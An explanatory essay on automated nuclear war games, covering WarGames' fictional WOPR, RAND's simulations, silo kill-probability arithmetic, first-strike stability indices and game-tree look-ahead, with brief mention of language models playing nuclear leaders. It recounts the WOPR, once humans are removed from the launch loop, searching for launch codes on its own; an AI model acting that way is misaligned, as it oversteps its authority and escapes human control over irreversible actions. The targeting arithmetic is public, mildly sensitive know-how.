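# Automated war games of nuclear exchanges as a guide to crisis decisions

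## Automated nuclear war games and the idea of deciding in advance

An automated war game is a contest between opposing sides in which computer programs replace some or all of the human players. American analysts have built such games since the early 1980s to work through crises between nuclear powers, from the first threat to the end of a nuclear exchange. The best-known example is the fictional WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), a computer in the film *WarGames*, which opened in June 1983. It is housed at NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, and fights the Third World War as a game every hour of the year. *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) transcribes the briefing that visitors to the command receive: "It estimates Soviet responses to our responses to their responses and so on." The WOPR also counts the dead and looks for ways to improve its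 score. John McKittrick, the computer specialist in charge of it, claims that it has already made the key decisions for every option in a nuclear crisis.

Apart from the plot, that claim is a proposal to do the thinking before a crisis. A government could play the war out many times in peacetime, keep the answers that turned out best, and look one up when it needs it. Such an answer is a pre-computed decision, meaning a response that someone (or some program) chooses before a crisis and stores for use when the crisis matches a description. American nuclear war plans also rest on options that staffs prepare long before any president has to pick one, but the WOPR's answers come from simulated wars against a simulated enemy. Whether the outcome of a simulated war can be good grounds for a real decision depends on what went into the simulation and what the leader does with the result.

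### The film and the real systems

By the time the film opened, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US military, had spent three years on programs that did this kind of nested guessing. The programs played both superpowers and projected how a conflict would develop before choosing a move. They followed rules that drew on human experts, whereas the WOPR improves by playing against itself. The WOPR also combines several jobs that could be done separately. It takes in data on the state of the world, plays the war, decides what each move does, and drives the displays officers rely on for warning of an attack. Because the same machine runs the game and the displays, David Lightman, a teenager who thinks he has dialled into a games company, can start a game called Global Thermonuclear War and convince a room full of officers that Soviet missiles are on their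 way.

McKittrick has also connected the machine to the missiles. Some launch crew members refused to turn their keys in a drill they took for a real attack, and his remedy, as the trade publication IT Brew recounts, is to "get the men out of the loop" and have an electronic relay carry out what the WOPR recommends. By the end, the program is searching for the launch codes on its own. In reality, the President holds the authority to use American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the command and communications network that supports this authority, which by one estimate has about 250 separate systems. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, remarks that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT, but he thinks the subject matters anyway, partly because AI systems are starting to offer decision support to human strategists. A realistic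 counterpart to the WOPR would be an adviser, which could influence decisions without being connected to the missiles.

At the end of the film, Lightman and the machine's designer, Stephen Falken, set the WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself until it finds only draws. It then runs through all its nuclear wars and finds that none has a winner. This illustrates mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can ruin the other whoever strikes first, which Grasso (2016), in *Falken's Maze*, likens to a stalemate in chess. A program can play every possible game of tic-tac-toe, and the rules settle who has won, but war has no complete list of moves and no agreed way to score the result. Mandel suggests that the film refers to the dispute over Presidential Directive 59, which Jimmy Carter issued in July 1980 and which aimed to deny an adversary its war aims and ensure that it lost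 more than it gained. By that standard, some of the WOPR's "draws" could come out better than others, so its conclusion depends on how somebody chose to score the wars.

### The basic terms

A war game is a structured contest in which players, human or machine, make decisions for opposing sides and see the consequences. Simulation is a broader term for any model that steps a situation forward in time according to rules, whether or not anyone makes choices within it. An exchange model, for example, is a program that calculates what survives on each side after nuclear strikes, using the weapons, targets and order of attack that an analyst supplies. It does not calculate whether either government would launch.

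The two sides in a war game are called Red and Blue. In American games, Blue is usually the United States and Red its adversary, but the names can be used for any two sides. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used them for two nuclear-armed nations with a long-standing border dispute, both played by AI. A player's options often form an escalation ladder, a list of actions ordered from mild to catastrophic, such as a diplomatic protest near the bottom, a blockade higher up and a strike on cities at the top. An adjudicator decides the results of the players' moves. In a tabletop game, the adjudicator is a person or a small panel, but in an automated game it can be a program, such as an exchange model once nuclear weapons are in use. The WOPR is both player and adjudicator, so a mistaken assumption about what missiles can do would corrupt both its choice of move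 and its account of the result, and nobody at NORAD would see a discrepancy between the two.

In the newest games, the player may be a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers prompts with text, including decisions and reasons.

Most of these games turn on deterrence, which means keeping an opponent from attacking by making it believe that the reply would cost more than the attack could gain. Deterrence comes under strain when one side thinks it could carry out a counterforce strike, an attack on the other's nuclear weapons and the bases and command posts behind them, and so blunt the reply before it comes. Launch under attack is one answer to that threat: a government fires its own missiles after sensors have reported incoming warheads and before those warheads land. (Usage is untidy here. Some writers treat "launch on warning" as the same thing,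 while the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) lists the two as separate terms.)

### The minutes available

Long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines nearer the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* also gives 30 and 15 minutes. To launch before impact, the United States would have to identify the attack, assess it, pass the news upward, decide and send the order within that time. Mechanical and administrative steps would take up some of it, and analysts estimate that the President would have under 10 minutes to take in the warning, look through the options and choose one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*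 (2024) repeats this estimate.

Allowing the President ten minutes for both flight times is a little odd, because a shorter flight leaves less time. In a thirty-minute flight, ten minutes for the President leaves about twenty for everything else. A missile from a submarine arrives in fifteen minutes, so the other steps would have to go much faster, or the President would have little or no time.

A stored answer is appealing because no staff could set up a war game, run it, argue about the result and brief a president in ten minutes. A fast program might manage the run, but somebody would still have to describe the crisis to it and judge the results. Garrett Gross, a computer-security executive whom IT Brew interviewed about the film, makes a similar case about network security. He argues that when an intruder is already moving through a network, a defence that waits for someone to click "approve"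 has lost, so people should write the policies beforehand and let the machine enforce them at its own speed. He also grants that nobody can imagine every scenario. A gap in the rules may be tolerable for a network, because an administrator can let a wrongly excluded user back in, but it is much more dangerous with ballistic missiles because nobody can call them back.

The ten-minute limit applies only if a leader wants to launch before the warheads land. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that no rule requires a president to launch when warning systems detect incoming missiles. Defenders of the current posture add that enough American forces would survive a first attack to retaliate, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Some analysts outside government question whether the United States should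 keep the option of prompt launch at all, because the time pressure could lead to an accidental launch.

In *WarGames*, Falken prevents a retaliation by persuading the general to wait out the attack shown on the screens, and the bases that should have been destroyed report that they are unharmed. If the film's planners had included only launch options in their games, they could not have found this choice however many games they ran. People decide which moves to allow before the first run, and ten minutes in a crisis is too short to reconsider that decision.

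### Four uses of a simulation

People run simulations of nuclear war to study forces, train people, explore possibilities, and recommend immediate action. A program that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless or dangerous for another.

Force analysts compare one arsenal or basing plan with another, asking, for example, whether more missiles would survive a first strike in silos or on mobile launchers. An exchange model can be badly off in absolute terms and still rank the options correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts 300 surviving warheads under plan A and 200 under plan B, when the true figures would be 150 and 100. An analyst who uses it to choose plan A has still chosen well. But suppose the country has adopted plan B, and the president's advisers believe that an effective reply needs at least 180 warheads. The model's prediction of 200 would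 then lead the president to believe that the country could absorb a first strike and reply effectively, when only 100 warheads would survive.

A game used for training can be less accurate about the enemy. It has to give officers practice with procedures, messages and hard choices, so Red only needs to behave plausibly, even if the real government in Moscow would behave differently. The drill at the start of the film is roughly this kind of exercise. Within the story, it is decent evidence of how launch crews respond to an order. McKittrick takes it as a reason to hand the work to a machine, but it provides no evidence about the WOPR's judgment.

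Exploration is the least demanding use of a war game, because a run has to be possible but need not be likely. Herman Kahn, a strategist who spent much of the 1950s at RAND, explored nuclear war on paper in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). As Grasso recounts, he asked how many fallout shelters a country would need, how many "megadeaths" it would suffer and how much of its farming and industry would survive. Even if only one run in a thousand turns up a route to war that nobody had considered, that run is useful, because people can then check whether the route exists. League and Dawson's game also seems best read as exploration, since the full title of their article answers its own question about the source of AI escalation with "We Don't Know". That uncertainty is a good reason to play more games, but not to take a player's advice.

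A recommendation for a live crisis needs nearly everything that the other uses can do without. Any figures the decision depends on have to be right in absolute terms, the simulated adversary has to respond as the real one would that week, and the simulated situation has to be close enough to the real one. No analyst has a month to look for mistakes before someone acts on the results.

Validation means testing whether a model is accurate enough for a particular use, so success in one use doesn't establish that the model is fit for another. A force planner's successful test of an exchange model provides evidence about weapons and targets, but not about whether Red would back down. The WOPR's enormous record of past games is an extreme example of this limit, because every one of those wars took place inside the program. A million of them would show the operators how the program's rules play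 out, but nothing new about Soviet leaders. Repetition reduces the random error in an estimate but doesn't correct a wrong assumption. Failures carry over between uses more readily than successes do. An arithmetical mistake in the exchange model, for example, is a problem for both the force planner and the president.

### From the map table to the language model

In the 1950s and 1960s, people played the war games. Grasso describes players at RAND sitting around a table with maps, charts and pre-written scenarios, acting as a world power or an army. Their colleagues worked on game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and looked to digital computers for help with tedious calculations. The RAND Strategy Assessment Center, a system begun in April 1980, automated the players by giving each superpower a rule-based program to make its decisions. People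 could still take over a side, but the game could run without them, so analysts could repeat a crisis with one assumption changed. In the 2020s, researchers began using language models as players. Payne reported in February 2026 on 21 games in which language models led fictional nuclear powers, and League and Dawson published their account that September.

The parts of a present-day system depend on one another in roughly the following order, which is also a sensible order in which to examine them:

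1. The exchange model, which calculates what survives on each side after nuclear strikes.
2. The look-ahead, a simulation inside the simulation, in which one side projects how the other will answer a plan.
3. The adversary model, meaning the rules, values or text prompt that determine how the simulated opponent behaves.
4. The language models that now play the leaders, whose choices may shift with the wording of the prompt, the setting and the model in use.
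5. The pre-computed decision, which turns a simulated outcome into an option on file.
6. The people who receive that option, with little time and with some degree of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt.

Both these parts and the system as a whole need validation, which is unusually hard because there has never been a nuclear exchange.

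## How a program calculates the result of a nuclear exchange

Analysts were calculating what would survive a nuclear exchange long before they automated the players in their war games. *Stability* (1958), a top-secret American paper on safeguards against surprise attack, modeled missile strikes and retaliation mathematically. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveyed more than 40 models from the open literature and found that they varied enormously in how successful they expected an attack on the other side's missiles to be. The arithmetic is fairly simple, and most of the disagreement comes from the numbers analysts put in and how they score the results.

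### Inventories and targets

The analyst begins with an inventory of each side's missiles, bombers and submarines, the warheads they carry, and the share that would be ready at the moment of attack. A submarine at sea is much harder to find than one in port. The next inputs describe how well the weapons work, and people have argued over these from the start. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer who later worked at RAND, was involved in one such argument in 1960, when the American services were debating their first joint nuclear war plan. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalls disputes about how many bombers would get through Soviet defences, how much bad weather would hamper aircraft from carriers and how hard Soviet factories would be to destroy. He writes that these disputes usually went unresolved because nobody had experienced all-out nuclear war.

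The program then assigns warheads to targets. In the method that Kent describes in the same memoir, a RAND publication, the attacker ranks targets by how many enemy warheads it can destroy with each of its own. Missile submarines in port come first, followed by bombers on the ground, missiles in hardened silos, and finally the stretches of sea or sky where submarines and bombers may be hiding. At some point down the list, the attacker does better to keep its remaining warheads or aim them at cities and industry.

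### One warhead against one silo

Silos, the underground concrete structures that house land-based missiles, take up most of the calculation, because a warhead has to land very close to destroy one. Reliability is the chance that the missile launches, flies properly and delivers a warhead that explodes. The kill probability is the chance that a warhead which has got that far destroys its target. The textbook formula is:

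P = 1 − 0.5^((R / CEP)²)

P is the kill probability. R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. It grows with the warhead's yield (its explosive energy) and shrinks with the hardness of the silo, which engineers express as the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). CEP, or circular error probable, is the median miss distance. Half the warheads land within this distance of the aim point. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, P is therefore 0.5. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and P is about 0.94.

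Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, examined the Soviet attack that most worried Washington at the time. A half-megaton warhead would have to explode within about 300 metres of an American Minuteman silo to destroy its missile, and the Soviet SS-19 missile had an estimated CEP of 250 metres. Dividing 300 by 250 gives 1.2, which squared is 1.44, so P is 0.63, matching their figure of 63 percent. With a CEP of 125 metres, P would be 0.98. Accuracy has this much influence because the formula squares the ratio, and Soviet tests of a better guidance system in 1977 started years of American talk about a "window of vulnerability". Hardening a silo lowers P. Leitenberg gives the example of a missile of moderate accuracy, which may seriously threaten a silo built for 300 psi but probably not one built for 2,000.

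Forecasts built on such numbers can change quickly. *ICBM vulnerability*, a review in the *American Journal of Physics*, concluded that American silos might still survive a missile attack at the time of publication but would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s.

The formula also assumes that a warhead always destroys a target within its lethal radius and never destroys one outside it, and that warheads scatter evenly around the target. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a teaching text from the Naval Postgraduate School, warns that people apply the formula where it is only approximate, for example when warheads scatter much more along the line of flight than across it.

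### Two warheads on each of 400 silos

Suppose Red attacks Blue's 400 silos and aims two warheads at each, from different missiles. Red's reliability is 0.9 and its kill probability is 0.8, so each warhead has a 0.72 chance of destroying its silo and a 0.28 chance of failing. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.078. About 31 of the 400 silos would therefore survive.

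If the reliability is 0.8 and the kill probability is 0.7, each warhead has a 0.56 chance of success. Both fail with a chance of 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.194, so about 77 silos survive. Each input fell by little more than a tenth, but the surviving force is about 2.5 times as large. The error looks smaller when measured by the share of silos Red destroys, which drops from 92 to 81 percent. Red's leaders would care more about the 77 surviving silos, since those missiles could be fired at Red.

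The difference matters less if Blue has other weapons. If every silo holds one warhead and Blue also has 200 warheads at sea, the totals are 231 and 277, and the second is only about a fifth larger than the first.

Bunn and Tsipis did this kind of sensitivity test with the real forces of 1983. In their base case, two warheads with a reliability of 75 percent were aimed at each of 1,000 Minuteman silos. They then changed the inputs by amounts they considered conservative:

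| Change from the base case | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Median miss distance 10% larger | 66% |
| Reliability 10% lower | 67% |
| Effective yield 25% lower | 66% |
| Silos 20% harder | 68% |
| First explosions interfere with the later warheads | 65% |
| All five changes together | 45% |

Better testing could narrow some of these ranges, but only up to a point. A new American missile typically had 25 to 30 flight tests during its early deployment. Most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000. No test had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. An attack would also need several hundred people to do their jobs on time, which is hard to express as a reliability figure.

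The 72 percent in the base case agreed well with the estimate of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bunn and Tsipis object to Americans treating this figure as what a Soviet planner could count on. They do not object to a defender using it, because a defender has reason to assume that the enemy's weapons work well. A cautious attacker would instead want to know the worst plausible result. They estimate that a Soviet planner could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half the force.

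### When warheads fail together

Multiplying 0.28 by 0.28 is valid only if the two warheads fail independently. *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a Union of Concerned Scientists report on missile defence, gives the general rule that such calculations hold only when every trial has the same chance of success and no outcome affects another.

The rule shows why Red should put the two warheads for each silo on different missiles. If both were on one missile, a single launch failure would lose them both. The silo's chance of survival would then be 0.1 (the missile fails) plus 0.9 × 0.04 (the missile works and both warheads miss), which is 0.136. On average, about 54 silos would survive instead of 31, although neither the reliability nor the kill probability would change.

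A fault shared by the whole force is worse. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a common defect disables all of Red's missiles, and that otherwise they all work. Each warhead still has a 0.72 chance of success, but 16 silos survive nine times out of ten, and all 400 survive the tenth time. The average is again about 54, a result that would never occur. A program that assumes independent failures and runs the attack thousands of times would mostly report between 26 and 37 surviving silos. That range would not show Red's leaders the one-in-ten chance that their attack destroys no silos.

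Errors in real missiles are probably partly independent and partly shared. Bunn and Tsipis discuss bias, an error that pushes many warheads the same way, such as a misjudged target position or an unexpected wind over a missile field. In an attack with 2,000 warheads, errors that vary from warhead to warhead average out, but a fully shared error does not, because it occurs once and affects every warhead. A bias under about 100 metres would hardly matter against silos hardened to 2,000 psi, but Bunn and Tsipis saw no realistic way to rule out a larger one.

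Warheads can also destroy each other, which is called fratricide. If two arrive together, the radiation from one explosion can disable the other warhead. If the second arrives a little later, it has to pass through the fireball, violent winds and debris, and would probably be destroyed if it hit a particle of a few grams at six kilometres per second. The attacker therefore has to wait several minutes between waves, which gives the defender time to launch its surviving missiles. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that fratricide and these launches would together cut the share of missiles destroyed from 72 to 56 percent, unless the attacker kept exploding warheads above the field to pin the survivors down. The analyst has to tell the program whether the defender launches.

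### From surviving warheads to a score

The simplest score is a count of the warheads left on each side. In the fictional attack, Red uses 800 warheads to destroy about 369 missiles. If each missile carried one warhead, Red has used more warheads than it destroyed, but if each carried ten, it has destroyed about 3,690, far more than it used. Bunn and Tsipis found the same effect in the Reagan administration's proposal to put 100 ten-warhead MX missiles into Minuteman silos. Even under unfavourable assumptions, the Soviet Union could have destroyed 770 American warheads with 200 of its own.

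Having more surviving weapons than the other side may not be an advantage. As Leitenberg describes the dispute, Paul Nitze, a veteran American official, argued that a successful Soviet strike on American missiles would leave the Soviet Union with so many weapons in reserve that the United States would not dare to retaliate, and that the expectation of this alone would allow nuclear blackmail. Richard Garwin, McGeorge Bundy and others answered that the strike would not succeed, and that nobody could assume the victim would hold back even if it did. They thought a country needs only the certain ability to do unacceptable damage in return. Analysts could therefore accept the same count of surviving weapons and disagree about whether a Soviet lead was dangerous.

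Kent and his colleague David Thaler tried to measure the outcome on a single scale in the 1989 RAND report *First-Strike Stability*. First-strike stability means that neither superpower thinks the two sides' forces give the other a motive to strike first. The usual test of deterrence compared what Moscow would lose by starting a war with what it would lose by leaving things as they were. Kent thought that leaders in a deep crisis might instead compare striking first with waiting to be struck.

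The method turns surviving warheads into damage with a curve for each country. The curve gives the percentage of national "value" that a number of warheads could destroy, where value includes population, war industry, forces for fighting abroad and the national leadership. It flattens as the attacker runs out of good targets. American value was more concentrated, so 2,000 weapons could damage 80 percent of it, compared with about 55 percent of Soviet value. The cost of the war to side A is then:

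Cost to A = D(A) + 0.3 × (1 − D(B))

D(A) is the fraction of A's value destroyed, and D(B) is the fraction of B's. Each country's loss is the fraction of its own value destroyed plus 0.3 times the fraction of the other's value that survives. If 70 percent of each country's value is destroyed, each has a loss of 0.70 + (0.3 × 0.30) = 0.79. The loss from war can never be negative on this scale, so neither country can come out better off than it would have been in peace.

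Kent and Thaler calculated the index by dividing each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, then multiplying the two ratios. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first, while an index near 0 means at least one side could escape almost unharmed by doing so.

Kent set the weight at 0.3 and says the method could accommodate any preference. The choice can decide which force looks safer. In this invented comparison, the two sides are identical and only the posture of their forces changes:

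| Posture | Damage to the side that strikes first | Damage to the side that strikes second | Index at weight 0.3 | Index at weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Y | 30% | 55% | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Posture Y is more stable if leaders care somewhat about hurting the enemy, and posture X is slightly more stable if they care only about their own losses. Analysts cannot tell from facts about missiles how much weight a particular government gives to hurting the enemy.

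The index also reaches 1 when both countries would lose everything whoever starts, because it measures only the advantage of going first. It leaves out how likely the other side is to strike, so it has the same value in a quiet week as in a crisis. Kent acknowledged that the expected loss from waiting depends on that likelihood. He kept the index separate from crisis stability, which includes stress, bad information and misread intentions, and which he didn't believe anyone could quantify. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, examined first-strike stability through models of how people make decisions.

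The method produced some surprising results when used to compare forces. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found no undue instability in the forces of the day, but warned that arms cuts could reduce stability if they removed weapons that were hard to destroy. Kent also concluded that sending more submarines to sea in a crisis would increase stability by reducing what the enemy could gain from striking. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the calculation to nationwide missile defences and found that they would generally erode stability. A moderately effective defence might stop a weakened retaliation but not a full first strike, so each side would have more reason to strike first.

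Kent once showed these results to a senior official of the American missile defence programme. The official pointed near the place on the chart where stability was lowest and said, "This is where we want to be." Kent took this as proof that no analysis would sway the programme's advocates. He may well have been right, but the index does not count the benefit of limiting damage to one's own country, and near that point a first strike would limit it considerably. Someone with that goal could therefore accept every number on the chart and still prefer that position.

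### Fire, smoke and a country that stops working

Lynn Eden's history *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes how, for decades, American planners calculated damage from blast but not from fire, although the fires from a large weapon over a city could destroy a wider area than the blast. Planners argued that fire was too unpredictable because it depends on the weather and on what there is to burn. Eden attributes the omission mainly to the planners' organisations, which had spent years building up data and methods for blast but had made no comparable effort for fire. Fire therefore looked less predictable than it would have after similar research.

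A model that leaves out fire also leaves out smoke. Smoke from burning cities could rise high enough to block sunlight, cool the surface and ruin harvests, including those of countries that took no part in the war. Scientists still dispute how much soot would reach that height, so any single figure would be a guess, including the zero that a model assumes when it omits smoke.

Losing communications can also make the surviving missiles useless. The 31 or 77 surviving silos in the fictional attack can retaliate only if an order reaches their crews. Leitenberg points out that an attack on command posts could be much smaller than an attack on the missiles and might still prevent a country from using them as planned. Social collapse is even harder to include in the calculation. The percentage of value destroyed counts people and factories, but a factory that is still standing produces nothing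 without power, transport or workers who have food.

Modellers reply that a ranking of two plans can still be right if the model's omissions affect both equally, and Kent says that he and his colleagues normally used the index for such comparisons. Modellers could also argue that leaving out fire and famine is cautious when assessing deterrence, because if blast alone would deter an enemy, fire and famine only add to the threat. This argument is weaker for a leader considering a small nuclear strike, because the underestimate makes the strike look more tolerable than it is. Kent's closing maxims for analysts include minimising their reliance on computers and avoiding "recommendations".

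Recent public studies provide some of the missing information. The Nuclear Targeting Project, which the Federation of American Scientists developed with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimates how many targets the United States may hold at risk in Russia and China, what forces different objectives would require, and how much fallout the strikes would produce. It builds on a 2001 NRDC study that contains a database of Russian targets, vulnerability ratings for Soviet-built silos, kill probabilities for one and two warheads, and casualty calculations. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to generate simulations of a conflict with China, and varied military assumptions and political ones, such as alliance cohesion and regime stability, from run to run.

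The US National Academy of Sciences has also set out scenarios for nuclear use. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes two of them: a Russian-American exchange of 2,000 warheads that begins with tactical weapons, and a smaller exchange of 400. The site's commentary objects that the study leaves out Israel, which by outside estimates has some 90 nuclear weapons but neither confirms nor denies having any. Leaving these weapons out of the inventory also excludes them from the rest of the calculation.

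## How a program looks ahead through moves and replies

An exchange model can estimate the results of a nuclear war once someone has decided who fires what. A player deciding whether to fire also has to estimate what the other side would do next. *Concepts and Models of Escalation* (Davis and Stan, 1984) describes a RAND design in which one superpower's program could make a tentative decision and then overrule it after projecting the opponent's likely response. Chess programs use the same basic method.

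### Working back from the end

A game tree is a diagram of the courses a game could take. It starts at the present position and splits wherever a player has a choice, with one branch for each option. It also splits at chance events, such as whether a missile works, and each of those branches has a probability. Every path ends in an outcome with a score, or payoff, for each side.

Backward induction solves the tree starting from the end. At the last decision on each path, the program assumes that the player picks the branch with the best payoff for itself, and records that payoff at the decision point. The decision before it now has known results, so the program can repeat the step there. At a chance event, it records the average of the branches' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. When it reaches the start, it has a best opening move and a full plan for both sides. *Game Theory*, a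 textbook chapter by Zagare, covers the method and applications in security studies.

Working backwards exposes empty threats. Suppose Red threatens to destroy Blue's cities unless Blue withdraws, but would be worse off carrying out the threat than doing nothing. Under backward induction, Red backs down at its last decision, so Blue can stay where it is. This conclusion holds only if Red's leaders would choose by those payoffs at that point.

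Minimax is the form of look-ahead search for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. This assumption fails in a nuclear crisis because both sides can lose. Red's most damaging reply to almost anything Blue does is full-scale war, which Red also wants to avoid. A minimax program would score nearly all of Blue's options as full-scale war and have little basis for choosing among them. The program therefore needs separate payoffs for Red.

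### A limited strike and a possible reply

Suppose Red has hit a Blue base with one small nuclear weapon, and Blue can either hold fire or make a limited reply. In this invented example, holding fire is worth −20 to Blue. A limited reply is worth −10 if Red then stops and −1000 if Red goes to full war. If p is the chance of full war after the reply, then:

Value of replying = −10 × (1 − p) − 1000 × p = −10 − 990p

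The reply scores better than −20 only if p is below 10/990, or about 1 percent. Blue should reply if p is half a percent, which makes the reply worth about −15, but hold fire if p is 2 percent, which makes it worth about −30.

The threshold is low because Blue stands to gain 10 points and risks losing 990. If Blue lost 60 points instead of 20 by holding fire, the threshold would rise to about 5 percent. If the loss from holding fire stayed at 20 but Blue lost 10,000 in a full war, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 percent.

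The example assumes that Red won't go to full war if Blue holds fire, but Red might. If the chance of that were 5 percent, Blue could accept a risk of up to about 6 percent when replying. In both cases, Blue needs to know whether replying would add more than about one percentage point to the chance of full war.

If Blue knew Red's payoffs and beliefs exactly, and Red always took the better option, p would be either 0 or 1 (ties aside). Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, explains in *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance* (1980) why governments are less predictable than that. A decision taken quickly in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies happen to be finished and how forceful particular advisers are. Schelling concluded that no government has a firm plan for every important contingency. Blue's estimate of p has to account for these factors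 as well as Red's interests.

### What Red expects of Blue

After the limited reply, Red can stop or launch a full first strike. Stopping is worth −30 to Red if Blue also stops, and −1000 if Blue strikes first. Striking first is worth −900. If q is the probability that Red gives to a Blue strike, then:

Value of stopping = −30 × (1 − q) − 1000 × q = −30 − 970q

Red would start a war that it scores at −900 to avoid one that it scores at −1000 only if it was almost sure that Blue's attack was coming. Here, that means a probability q above 870/970, or about 0.90.

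Blue's p is therefore the chance that Red's q is above 0.90, at least if Red chooses by calculation, so Blue's best move depends on a guess about Red's guess. Replying scores better if Blue sees one chance in 200 that Red would mistake a limited reply for the start of an all-out attack, but holding fire scores better if Blue sees one chance in 50. Most people would call both "very unlikely", and it is hard to think of any intelligence report that would let Blue tell them apart.

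Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, made the same calculation for the two superpowers. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk":

Critical risk = (value if both wait − value of striking first) / (value if both wait − value of waiting while the other side strikes)

The payoffs for striking first and second depend on the kind of calculation an exchange model performs, so an error in that calculation also shifts this threshold. If Blue's missiles were easier to destroy and Red lost 500 points by striking first instead of 900, Red's critical risk would fall from 0.90 to about 0.48.

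Ellsberg applied the idea to a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The missiles would slightly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first, but they would also make an American first strike much worse for it. Soviet leaders would therefore prefer to strike first even if they were less certain that an American attack was coming. The missiles would also make striking first more attractive to the United States, giving Soviet leaders more reason to expect an attack. Ellsberg thought his framework was good for raising such questions, but "in no sense a machine for providing answers".

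### Where the nesting stops

Red's estimate of q depends on what Red thinks Blue expects Red to do, which depends on what Blue thinks Red expects, and so on. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this chain could drive two rational sides into a war that neither wanted. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

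Schelling tried giving a separate probability to each layer of "he thinks I think", but found no rule that generates the series. Each layer has to be guessed afresh, so the chain is only as long as a player has the time or stamina to make it. He then gave each side one probability, the chance that it would attack when it should not, and assumed that both sides knew both probabilities. Peace scored 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. When each side had a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, trying to keep the peace was worth 0.64 and attacking was worth 0.4, so both held back. When the chance was 0.8, the values were 0.04 and 0.1, so both attacked. Between rational players, the fear of attack either made no difference to their choices or led to certain war, rather than building up by degrees.

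Schelling recovered the spiral by letting fear raise the chance of a mistake. A government that expects an attack may require less evidence before it concludes that a radar contact is an attack. A false alarm is then more likely to provoke a launch, and if the other side notices the lower standard, it has reason to lower its own. A tree in which each player picks its best branch leaves out this route to war unless the programmer adds a chance event whose probability rises with each side's fear.

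A program cannot compute an infinite chain of beliefs about beliefs, so it has to stop at some level. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) presents a planning method that starts with a level-0 agent, which treats everything the other side does as noise in its surroundings. A level-1 agent can model its opponent as level 0, a level-2 agent can model its opponent as level 1, and so on. Because a level-0 agent does not model its opponent's reasoning, the program needs another way to predict the opponent's actions, and a simple one is to give every action the same probability. The agents in *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) also begin with an opponent that acts at random, while *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) begins with simple reactive agents that do not model anyone.

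Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that an agent with a limited number of levels could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. But adding levels takes much more computation. If the program considers ten models of the other side at each level, it must solve on the order of 1,000 planning problems for three levels and 10,000 for four.

The stopping point can also reverse the advice. The table applies three stand-ins to the same crisis, with the payoffs unchanged:

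| What Blue's program assumes | Chance of full war after a limited reply | Better move for Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red picks at random between stopping and striking | 50% | Hold fire |
| Red calculates, and expects Blue to pick at random between stopping and striking | 0% | Reply |
| Red calculates, and expects Blue to pick at random between stopping and nine kinds of first strike | 100% | Hold fire |

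In the last row, nine of Blue's ten options are strikes, so Red's q is 0.9, just over its threshold of 0.897. The programmer has split one of Blue's options into nine without changing either side's weapons or aims.

### A published deterrence tree

*Decision Trees for Analysis of Strategies to Deter Limited Nuclear Use* (Edmunds, Garrett and Wuest, 2018) presents a tree of this kind from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the tree, Red considers invading an ally of Blue. It decides whether to mobilise and then whether to attack. If the attack stalls, Red can send more conventional forces, use a tactical nuclear weapon (one meant for military targets in the region) or back down.

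The tree is meant to show what Blue could do to change Red's mind, but Blue makes no decisions in it. Blue's replies are chance events whose probabilities represent Red's expectations. For example, if Red overruns a fully mobilised Blue force, Red gives a 0.01 probability to a nuclear reply, 0.6 to more conventional forces and 0.39 to surrender. The analysts therefore model Red and Red's view of Blue, but there is no further level of reasoning because that view is a set of fixed probabilities.

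Those numbers came from interviews with one expert on deterrence policy, Jacek Durkalec. He also stood in for Red's leaders when the analysts needed to know what Red values. He judged that risking nuclear escalation was as bad for Red as 30,000 military casualties. If Red fires a second nuclear weapon, that branch of the tree ends with this fixed penalty.

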